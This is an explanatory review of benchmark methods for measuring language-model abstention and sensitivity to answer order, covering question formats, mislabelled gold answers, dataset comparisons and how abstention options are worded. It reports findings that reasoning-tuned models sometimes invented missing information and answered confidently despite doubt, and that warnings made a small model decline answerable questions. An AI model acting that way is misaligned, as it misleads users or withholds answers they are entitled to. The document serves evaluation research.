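# Measuring abstention and order sensitivity on factual questions with verifiable answers

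## What the two measurements need from a question

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know". Order sensitivity is any change in the model's reply caused only by the order of the answer options. Both affect how far people can trust a model's answers. A model that never abstains will guess when it doesn't know the answer, and a model whose choice changes with the order of the options is responding to something other than their content.

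Researchers usually measure abstention and order sensitivity with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions given to many models. Multiple choice is a common format because, as Hanna and Feng (2026) note in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, it costs little to run and a program can score it. Each question has a gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct.

### One question in four versions

ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, includes this one: "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The gold label is heat. The table shows the question's options in two orders, each with and without a way to abstain.

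| Letter | Dataset's order | Rotated order | Dataset's order, abstention offered | Rotated order, abstention offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heat | electrical | heat | electrical |
| B | light | heat | light | heat |
| C | solar | light | solar | light |
| D | electrical | solar | electrical | solar |
| E | | | I don't know | I don't know |

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave the versions without "I don't know" to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. In the dataset's order, the model picked A, which was correct. It picked A again in the rotated order, where A was "electrical", and in two further rotations, where A was "solar" and then "light". Those three answers were wrong, but a benchmark that used only the dataset's order would have credited the model with knowing what radiators do.

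Phi-3-mini chose the same letter every time, but the content at that letter changed, so researchers count changes by content. A model that picked "heat" every time would have answered A, B, C and D in turn, and would count as perfectly stable. Phi-3-mini also showed partial knowledge of the answer. In the three orders where it was wrong, "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability across the four letters, and nearly all the rest went to the option at A.

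The last two columns allow the model to abstain, which the others don't. Without the fifth option, a model has to choose a letter even when it can only guess, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Adding that option means every reply falls under one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Example, with "heat" at A and "I don't know" at E | What the scorer needs to recognise it |
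|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | The gold label |
| Wrong | B, C or D | The gold label |
| Abstained | E | The list of options |
| Unreadable | An empty reply, or text that breaks off before naming a choice | A rule for extracting a choice from text |

Benchmarks differ in how they score unreadable replies. Hanna and Feng count them as incorrect in their main accuracy figure, whereas Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, exclude them from their calculations. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks both unreadable replies and abstentions as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator and none can raise its apparent accuracy by skipping hard questions. That is defensible for an exam, but it hides abstention, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that giving mistakes and abstentions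 the same score encourages guessing. A study of abstention has to keep the four counts separate, however it later scores them.

### The formats

Multiple choice is one of several closed formats, meaning formats in which the question comes with a list of its possible replies. The radiator question can take any of these forms:

- Multiple choice: the model picks one option from a list, as above.
- True-false: the model judges a statement, such as "A radiator gives off heat", as true or false.
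- Support-refute: the model judges whether a claim is supported or refuted, often with a third verdict for insufficient evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies this format to scientific claims, with abstention as the third possibility.
- Short answer: the model replies in a few words of its own, and the scorer checks them against a reference answer. A prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) asks for a single entity, as concise as possible, and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
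- Open-ended: the model explains what a radiator does at whatever length it likes, and a person or another model judges the result.

Short-answer and open-ended questions are not closed formats. They can still have a gold label, but they have no options to rearrange.

### Lack of knowledge and safety refusals

Models can decline to answer for reasons other than missing knowledge. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace abstention to three sources: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give a pair of prompts for each source, differing only in the part that supplies the reason to decline. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. "Who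 wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about an invented book, while the paired question is about *Pride and Prejudice*, whose author is well known. A model may refuse on safety grounds to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, but it should not refuse to write one on planning the week's meals.

Measuring abstention on factual questions is meant to test only the model's knowledge. A model that refuses to explain lock-picking may still be able to do so, so the refusal isn't evidence that it lacks the knowledge. For this reason, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests abstention and safety refusal with separate sets of questions. Unambiguous questions on harmless subjects avoid most of the problem, but a question about the toxic dose of a common medicine has a verifiable answer and might still trigger a safety refusal. A scorer should record such refusals separately from "I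 don't know".

In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three standards for when a model should abstain. The first is when the knowledge was missing from its training data or came from unreliable sources, the second is when its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not encode the knowledge, and the third is when its answer would be incorrect. They adopt the third because users interact with a model's text and never see its parameters or training data. This standard is also the easiest to apply from outside the model, since it requires only a reply and a gold label.

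### What a known answer adds to an abstention rate

Wilcox and colleagues wrote 194 questions from research papers on the Arctic and gave each one four options plus "I abstain from answering". When the correct option was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 0.0% of its replies and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Whether either rate is good depends on how the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. Astra was right to abstain if it would have got all of those questions wrong, but if it would have got them right, abstaining lost more than half of its useful answers.

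Wilcox and colleagues call all of these false abstentions because a valid answer was available. Their standard is harsher than that of Feng and colleagues. If a model can't tell which of four options is right and declines to answer, it commits a false abstention on the Arctic questions, but Feng and colleagues want it to decline if its pick would have been wrong. The two standards serve different needs, so a reader of an abstention figure has to find out which one it uses.

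A tester can learn what a model would have answered by requiring it to answer. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) run each model twice. In the first pass, the model may decline, and they sort its replies into correct, incorrect and refused. In the second, they ask the refused questions again, instruct the model not to abstain, and compare its answers with the known ones. Suppose a model declines 30 questions out of 100 and, when forced to answer, gets 24 of them wrong. Then 24 abstentions prevented an error and 6 withheld a correct answer. If the proportions were reversed, the abstention rate would still be 30%, but most of the abstentions would have withheld correct answers.

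Multiple choice complicates this arithmetic because blind guessing among four options would get 7 or 8 of those 30 questions right, so 6 correct answers don't show that the model knew anything. Pan and colleagues used questions with short factual answers, where lucky guesses are much rarer. They also observe that an instruction to be more cautious can raise the refusal rate without making the model any better at telling which questions it would get wrong. Without known answers, a researcher can't distinguish greater caution from a better ability to identify those questions.

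### What it adds to a count of changed replies

Measuring order sensitivity depends less on the gold label. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's reply changes when only the option order changes, and a tester computes it by comparing the model's replies with one another. Even without a label, the tester can conclude that a model that switches between options must have been wrong at least once, because only one option is right.

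The label for the correct answer shows whether a reply switched from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong option to another. Accuracy figures don't capture much of this movement. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested nine models that select from supplied lists of labels. On tasks with graded scales, two random orders of the same labels led to the same verdict on only 58% to 78% of items, depending on the model. Yet shuffling changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, because gains and losses offset each other and switches between wrong labels don't affect accuracy. Accuracy on these tasks was only about 22% to 29%, which leaves far more room for wrong-to-wrong switches than an ordinary quiz does.

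The label is also needed when a model's reply never changes, because a consistent reply can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues tried a remedy that combines a model's probabilities under each order with those under the reverse order. It reduced flips considerably and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. However, the share of those questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, an increase that the flip rate alone would not show.

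The label is just as useful when the question is changed by adding an "I don't know" option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) put 400 multiple-choice questions to four small models, with and without that option. Across the 1,600 pairs of replies, the models chose "I don't know" 32 times and switched to a different substantive answer 439 times. They switched from 14% of their initially right answers and 47% of their initially wrong ones, so most of the answers they abandoned had been wrong. Some of this switching may reflect order sensitivity, since the new option was inserted at a random position and shifted the letters of the options below it.

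### Why closed formats suit both measures

With listed replies, scoring mostly means comparing letters. In the short-answer version of the radiator question, "thermal energy" is surely correct but "infrared" is arguable, so someone has to decide whether to accept it. Abstentions are also harder to score in short answers. Picking option E is clearly an abstention, but Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions of the form "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which one scorer could count as declining and another as an attempt.

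A closed format also provides options to reorder. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) limits its definition of order sensitivity to cases where the order of the options carries no meaning. Most factual questions meet that condition. For example, heat is the right answer wherever it appears in the list. "All of the above" is an exception, because it makes little sense at the top of a list. In a sample of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hanna and Feng found 78 with an option of this type. A closed format also has drawbacks, since it rewards lucky guesses and shows the model the right answer among the options.

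Even an exact count of changed answers doesn't show what caused them, because many commercial models vary their replies when the prompt stays the same. On a subset of MMLU, Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave different answers to 1.7% of questions when they repeated an identical prompt, and to 1.6% when they changed the order. For GPT-6 Luna the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%. Only the excess over plain repetition is evidence of order sensitivity, so this test detected none in GPT-6.1 Sol.

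### Comparing models and relying on one

Models can rank differently on accuracy and stability. On Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini (84.5% against 81.8%) but changed its answer slightly more often (on 22.5% of questions against 20.3%). Accuracy rankings can also depend on the order of the answer options. In Ok and colleagues' study of open models, rotating the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs across benchmarks with at least three options. A narrow lead on a leaderboard may therefore reflect the order of the options.

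Someone who relies on a single model has a more practical interest in these measurements. A pharmacist who asks which of four drugs is safe to combine with a fifth lists the names in one order, sees one reply, and can't tell from it whether a different order would have changed the answer. If the model almost never abstains, the fact that it named a drug instead of saying "I don't know" is also no reason to trust its choice.

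## Selecting questions and checking their labels

A faulty question can make a reliable model look unreliable. If the gold label is wrong, the scorer counts a correct reply as an error, and if two options are right, a model that alternates between them appears sensitive to order. A tester can catch many of these faults before running any model. Each question needs a single correct answer, stable over time and traceable to a source. The set needs few wrong labels, little overlap with the models' training data, a spread of difficulty, and correct answers balanced across positions or verdicts.

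### One lasting answer with a source

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for writing SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short-answer questions from OpenAI. The rules excluded "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. A writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. Some ambiguous questions remained, such as one asking what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015. If a multiple-choice version listed both years, a model could pick 2014 in one order and 2015 in another and be right each time, but the change would raise its flip rate and one of the answers would be marked wrong.

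If a question has no right option, a model that correctly declines to answer is scored as making a false abstention. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that some MMLU questions lost their correct answer when five options were cut to four.

Answers also have to stay correct over time. SimpleQA's question writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy* without naming a season, because the answer changes during the series. FACTS Parametric, a question set described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), likewise accepts only fixed facts, such as the capital of France, or facts tied to a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995. An outdated label penalises the models with the most recent information, so newer models seem to do worse than older ones on the affected questions, and they give the same "wrong" answer in every order.

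A source lets the tester settle disputes about a label. For SimpleQA, a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. The origins of MMLU's questions are harder to trace. Gema and colleagues found college chemistry questions whose labels differed, for unknown reasons, from the answers in the original source. They also found that reputable sources sometimes conflict, for example on how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. When a label has no source and strong models all give answers that differ from it, the tester can't tell whether the question is hard or the label is wrong.

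### How a wrong label distorts the results

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 50 of them mislabelled, and a model answers 5% of questions wrongly, whether or not the label is correct. The model makes about 48 errors on the 950 correctly labelled questions. It answers about 47 of the 50 mislabelled questions correctly, but the scorer counts those answers as errors. It answers the other two or three wrongly, and these also count as errors unless it picks the option falsely labelled as correct. The model therefore appears wrong on about 97 questions, close to 10%, and about half of those apparent errors are due to wrong labels.

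The same labels also make models look more alike. A model that is wrong on 1% of questions would appear wrong on about 6%, so a fivefold difference in real error rates would appear less than twofold.

A wrong label doesn't affect the flip rate, but it can make the scorer record the wrong direction for a flip. Suppose the true answer is C but the label is B. If a model switches from C to B, it has gone from right to wrong, but the scorer records a move from wrong to right. If it switches from C to D, the scorer records a move between two wrong answers.

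Wrong labels also distort the scoring of abstentions. If a model declines a mislabelled question and then answers it correctly when forced to, the scorer marks the answer wrong. The abstention then gets credit for preventing an error, although the model withheld a correct answer. Answer removal also fails on these questions, because deleting the option labelled correct leaves the true answer on the list.

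### Measured error rates and what the revisions removed

Gema and colleagues measured MMLU's faults by having 14 experts check 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. These 5,700 questions form MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but only 1.42% simply have the wrong label. Another 2.47% are unclear, 0.44% have unclear options, 1.54% have more than one right option, and 0.62% have none. Using 6.49% in the calculation above would overstate the damage, since a model can still match the label on an unclear question or one with two right answers.

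The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, the experts found faults in 57 of 100 questions, and 33 of those 57 had the wrong label. In nine other subjects they found none. MMLU-Redux marks each fault but keeps the original question and label, so a tester has to filter out the marked questions.

Filtering raised the accuracy of ten leading models on virology from 55–60% to 86–93%. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth of the ten to joint first. But only 43 questions remained, so a single question separated first place from fifth. Rankings changed much less in *From Small to Large* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 labels on medical questions and a second review upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two that had tied. Bad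 labels lowered accuracy in both cases, but their effect on rankings is less predictable.

Wei and colleagues asked a third person to answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions. That person's answers did not match the labels for 56 of them. The automatic grader had made a mistake on 15 of these and the third person on 13, which left 28 questions with a real problem. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%.

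Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the questions they removed had correct labels.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
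| Drop ambiguous questions and conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, 145 of them for ambiguity or conflicting sources. Those 145 were 12% of the questions remaining at that stage, four times the rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. The two figures are compatible because, in earlier steps, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all missed. A wrong label makes a correct answer count as a miss, so favouring missed questions also raises the share of wrong labels.

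Few testers can afford 14 experts, and several groups have used models' replies to look for bad labels. On a sound question, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for questions where weaker models matched the label more often, using replies from 114 models to seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, although another model, GPT-5.4, did most of the judging. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used a similar method to point experts to suspect questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

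These automatic checks can help a tester decide which questions to review first, but a question that passes them may still be faulty. The signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) caught only 22% to 44% of the flaws that MMLU-Redux's experts had marked, though the sample had only nine such flaws.

### Overlap with training data

The facts behind the questions should usually be in a model's training data. FACTS Parametric requires every answer to appear in Wikipedia so that models have probably had a chance to learn it. But the training data should not contain the test question together with its label. A model that has memorised the answer's text will rarely abstain or flip, so it will look more reliable on that question than on others about the same subject. If it has memorised only the answer's letter, its accuracy will drop when the options move.

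Wrong labels can reveal memorisation, since a model has little other reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel found that one model, trained to rate other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for comparable models. They couldn't tell whether the questions were in its training data or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

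In professional law and formal logic, models matched the labels of faulty questions at least as often as those of sound ones, which led Gema and colleagues to suspect memorisation. But 20 of the 31 faulty questions in those subjects had more than one right option, which weakens this evidence because a model could match the label just by knowing the material.

*The Metanym Game* (2026) points out that overlap between a public test and training data raises every model's accuracy if all the models have seen the test equally often, but exaggerates the advantage of newer and larger models if they have seen more of it. Testers can search for overlap when the training data are public. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models on 1,000 short-answer questions, found 86 that overlapped with the models' later training data, and repeated the analysis without them. None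 of the conclusions about the study's hypotheses changed.

### Spread of difficulty

A question that a model always gets right reveals little about either behaviour, because abstaining can't prevent an error and the answer stays the same when the options are reordered. A few such questions are still worth keeping because they can show that a model is too cautious. If the model never gets a question right, declining is always the better reply, so a model that declines everything looks perfect on these questions. Reordering the options may change which wrong option it picks, but can't change its accuracy. The informative questions are those near the edge of the model's knowledge, which it sometimes gets right and where either answering or declining could be the better reply.

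Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer, which was usually correct. Questions that no model gets right are worth checking for wrong labels before they are removed. *From Small to Large* lists 94 unsolved questions on which at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, contradicting the label. The audit upheld an objection to 59 of them.

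A tester who wants questions of varied difficulty needs an estimate of difficulty that doesn't come from the models being tested. One such estimate is the popularity of a question's subject, which is included in PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short-answer questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each is listed with the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least viewed subjects. Moon divided PopQA into ten equal groups by popularity and drew 50 questions from each, so that obscure subjects counted as much as famous ones. Popularity is a poor guide to difficulty for some kinds of question, because models can often guess, for example, an obscure person's country from their name.

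Selecting questions by which models fail on them can bias comparisons between models. When building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had missed. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, and two later Claude models scored about 4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed. The filter may have disadvantaged GPT-4o and the later Claude models by removing questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude could answer.

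### Balance across positions and verdicts

If A is the correct answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions, a model that always picks A scores 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same set makes a model that tends to pick D look worse than it is. A tester can correct the imbalance by rotating the options so that the right answer appears in each position equally often, as Moon did with 500 questions from MMLU-Redux.

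That remedy isn't available for true-false and support-refute questions. If 70% of the claims are true, a model that answers "true" every time scores 70%, so the tester has to add false claims or drop true ones to balance the set. Short-answer sets can be unbalanced too. Models often answer PopQA's questions about colour with "red", the most common answer, and are right often enough to appear to know more than they do.

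### Two standards for when to abstain

The choice of questions also depends on which ones the tester thinks a model should decline. One standard, from Feng and colleagues, is that a model should decline any question it would get wrong, so the questions to decline vary by model. SimpleQA follows this standard, since every question has an answer and the ideal model skips only those it isn't confident about. No model can identify its wrong answers with certainty, so Moon's version is that a model should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a given threshold.

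Under the other standard, which depends on the question, a model should decline questions that nobody could answer as asked and answer all others. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer this without knowing the dog's weight.

Under both standards, a model should decline unanswerable questions. The standards differ on answerable questions that the model would get wrong, and this difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are given 120 questions, 20 of them unanswerable. If forced to answer, each model would get 40 of the 100 answerable questions right and 60 wrong.

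| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, of the 20 unanswerable questions | 10 | 18 |
| Declined, of the 60 it would get wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Declined, of the 40 it would get right | 0 | 0 |
| Correct abstentions by the model-dependent standard | 60 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Correct abstentions by the question-dependent standard | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False abstentions by the question-dependent standard | 50 | 5 |

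P is much better at recognising questions it can't answer correctly, and Q is better at recognising defective questions. Published results show a similar contrast. GPT-4o declined only 1.0% of SimpleQA questions and got 60.8% wrong, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it was one of the two best models at declining unanswerable questions.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning fine-tuning

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to detect models that abstain too readily. They took 17 from earlier work. For the other three, they copied answerable questions from established mathematics and science tests and deleted the information that came before the final question. Each question has a label for whether the model should abstain, and another model judges whether it did. The judge agreed with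 human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may be due to grading error.

The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, a false premise, missing context, an unclear intention, a subjective answer, or an answer that may have changed since training. Questions in the last group only loosely count as unanswerable, since a person with current information might know the answer. The subjective questions, which include moral dilemmas, are of little use for testing factual knowledge.

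The benchmark's best-known finding is that models declined fewer unanswerable questions after reasoning fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the models they were built from, and the share of unanswerable questions declined was 24% lower on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and made it worse at abstaining on one dataset. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

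This finding applies to unanswerable questions. SimpleQA, whose questions are answerable, gave the opposite result. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini declined 28.5% of questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, and was right on slightly more of those it answered (11.3% against 8.7%). This comparison is less controlled, because the two models may differ in more than their reasoning training. Even so, a drop on AbstentionBench is not evidence that a model has become worse at declining answerable questions when it doesn't know the answer.

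### Comparing the datasets

TriviaQA is the oldest of the common choices. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected its questions from trivia websites and then searched for supporting documents. They report that the documents contained the answer to 79.7% of questions for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the wider web. The labels for the remaining questions are not necessarily wrong, because these figures describe only the documents.

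GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, keeps only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. This filter is a strong check on the labels, but the questions are no longer difficult for leading models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves about seven wrong answers to study.

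| Dataset | Questions | Origin of the answers | Label quality | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 short-answer | 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Some questions contain phrases like "this year" | Too easy to separate leading models |
| PopQA | About 14,000 short-answer | Wikidata | Depends on Wikidata being complete | Wide, with a popularity figure for each question |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short-answer | Web pages, with two people agreeing | About 3% faulty | Chosen to be hard for GPT-4 models |
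| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 short-answer | SimpleQA's, checked again | Ambiguous and conflicting answers removed | Hard without web search |
| MMLU | 14,042 multiple-choice | Exams and textbooks, poorly documented | 6.49% faulty, 1.42% with the wrong label | Small commercial models exceed 80% |
| MMLU-Redux | 5,700 multiple-choice | MMLU's, checked by experts | Faults marked but left in place | As MMLU |
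| GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice | Specialists in each field | Two experts agreed with each label | Leading models exceed 95% |

For abstention, PopQA and SimpleQA Verified are the most useful of these, provided the model cannot access the web. Haas and colleagues found that search tools bring scores on SimpleQA Verified close to perfect. Without tools, the models they tested answered between 34% and 99% of its questions, so the set can show large differences in abstention.

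Measuring order sensitivity requires questions with answer options, so the filtered part of MMLU-Redux is the natural choice for small and mid-sized models. To get harder questions, a tester can write wrong options for a short-answer set, but each new option needs checking too. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, the researchers inserted city names into questions about places, and these sometimes turned out to be plausible answers.

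## Offering abstention in multiple-choice questions

How often a model abstains depends partly on how the tester lets it abstain. The table shows the main ways to offer abstention, using the question "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", whose gold label is "heat".

| Set-up | Options shown | Way to decline | Right reply if the model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | heat, light, solar, electrical | None | heat |
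| Permission in the instructions | heat, light, solar, electrical | "If you are unsure, write ABSTAIN" | heat |
| Printed "I don't know" | heat, light, solar, electrical, I don't know | The fifth option | heat |
| Printed "none of the above" | heat, light, solar, electrical, none of the above | The fifth option | heat |
| Answer removal | light, solar, electrical | Printed or in the instructions | Decline |

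Requiring the model to answer every question shows which ones it can get right, so this set-up serves as the baseline for the others. It can't show whether the model is cautious, because the model has no way to decline.

Allowing abstention in the instructions leaves the list of options unchanged, so the replies are easy to compare with forced answers, but the wording needs care. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test of 1,000 four-option questions that first required an answer and then allowed the reply "5" to abstain. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A reply of "5" may therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer or the effect of the warning.

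Printing an abstention option makes it harder to overlook, but a model that picks at random from five options, including that one, will abstain a fifth of the time. The option's position can also matter. The effect of printing it varies with the question format. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that an "Unknown" option changed multiple-choice results little but sharply raised abstention on true-false questions.

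Removing the correct answer turns an ordinary question into one that the model should decline. The tester can delete the correct option or replace it with another wrong one. Replacement keeps the number of options constant, so the model can't detect the change from the length of the list, but someone has to check that the new option is wrong.

### Two different statements

The option "I don't know" lets a model report that it doesn't know the answer, while "None of the above" is a claim about the other options that is true or false regardless of what the model knows. This difference matters most when the correct option is missing.

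| | "Heat" is on the list | "Heat" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Both statements are false | "None of the above" is true and "I don't know" is false |
| The model doesn't know the answer | "I don't know" is true and "none of the above" is false | Both statements are true, but "none of the above" may be a lucky guess |

A model can also reach "none of the above" by elimination. If it can rule out light, solar and electrical energy, it can answer correctly without thinking of heat.

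*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared different wordings of an option to decline for medical questions. It replaced the correct answer with this option and left three wrong answers. On difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the option more than 50% of the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance".

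Guo and colleagues treat the three wordings as equivalent ways to decline and conclude that models avoid admitting uncertainty. But part of the drop may occur because a model that has worked out the diagnosis and sees that it isn't listed is not uncertain, so "none of the above" describes its position better than "I don't know". Even so, the model then chose a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than declining with an awkwardly worded option.

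The wording of the abstention option should match the purpose of the test. "I don't know", offered alongside the correct option, suits a test of whether a model declines questions it would get wrong. If the test removes the correct option to see whether the model notices, "None of the above" is appropriate.

### Abstain-QA and its matrix

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) combined the two statements in one option, "I Don't Know/None of the above". Each of the 2,900 questions in their dataset, Abstain-QA, has five options, including this one. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from PopQA, and wrote 900 about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that they expected models to know less well. In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, which made the combined option the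 right choice.

They sort the replies into a matrix that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The counts below are for GPT-4 Turbo on the MMLU questions, calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answerable questions | 385 | 103 | 12 |
| 500 unanswerable questions | Not possible | 370 | 130 |

The model abstained on 14.2% of all questions, but this overall rate doesn't show the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. The model answered 77% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 26% of the unanswerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues also report a precision of about 45%, where precision is the share of substantive answers that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the mix of questions, because 370 of the 473 wrong answers came from the unanswerable half. On the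 answerable questions alone, it was 79%.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but the effects of the instructions are still of interest. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, its correct abstentions rose from 130 to 197. When they also warned that a wrong answer could have extreme consequences, the number rose to 295. False abstentions rose from 12 to 20 and then to 39, a small increase compared with the gain in correct abstentions.

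The same warning worked much less well on Mistral 7B, a small model. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 26.2% to 55.4%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. Without such reasoning, the share it declined rose from 18.6% to 71.4%, and its accuracy fell from 46.6% to 26.6%. In both cases, the warning mostly made the model more cautious on all questions, answerable or not. A harsher prompt, in which the user claimed to face prison for the model's mistakes, raised Mistral 7B's abstentions less than the plain warning did.

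Madhusudhan and colleagues defend the combined option by arguing that the model gives no substantive answer in either case. That is reasonable for a tester who only wants to know how often users would receive a wrong answer. But the combined option doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's 12 false abstentions were admissions of ignorance or incorrect claims that the correct option was missing.

Their sample questions also show a risk in replacing answer options. One unanswerable question about Carnatic music lists the same raga (a melodic framework) twice. A model that expects a single right answer could rule out both copies without knowing anything about the music.

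### "None of the above" as the correct answer

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions: the ordinary version, one where "None of the above" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer, and one where it replaced a wrong option. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" was right and 67.4% when it was wrong.

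These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. When "none of the above" became the right answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 88.0% to 38.4%. People have similar trouble. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct.

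Part of the models' drop in accuracy may come from questions that don't suit a "none of the above" option. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the correct option is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces that option, "an embryo" becomes tempting because an embryo is at the previous stage. Questions that ask for the best or largest item on a list are worse, because removing the correct option makes another item the best or largest.

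Tam and colleagues therefore kept only questions with a single exact answer and options that don't form a natural progression. They used GPT-4o to apply these rules, but its labels matched human labels on only 72.4% of 200 sampled questions, so some unsuitable questions probably remained. Accuracy fell least in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then look for it among the options, and most in subjects such as business ethics, where another option may be defensible.

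The wording of the abstention option also made a difference. GPT-4o mini correctly chose this option 37.6% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found" and 49.4% of the time when the wording was that none of the options was correct.

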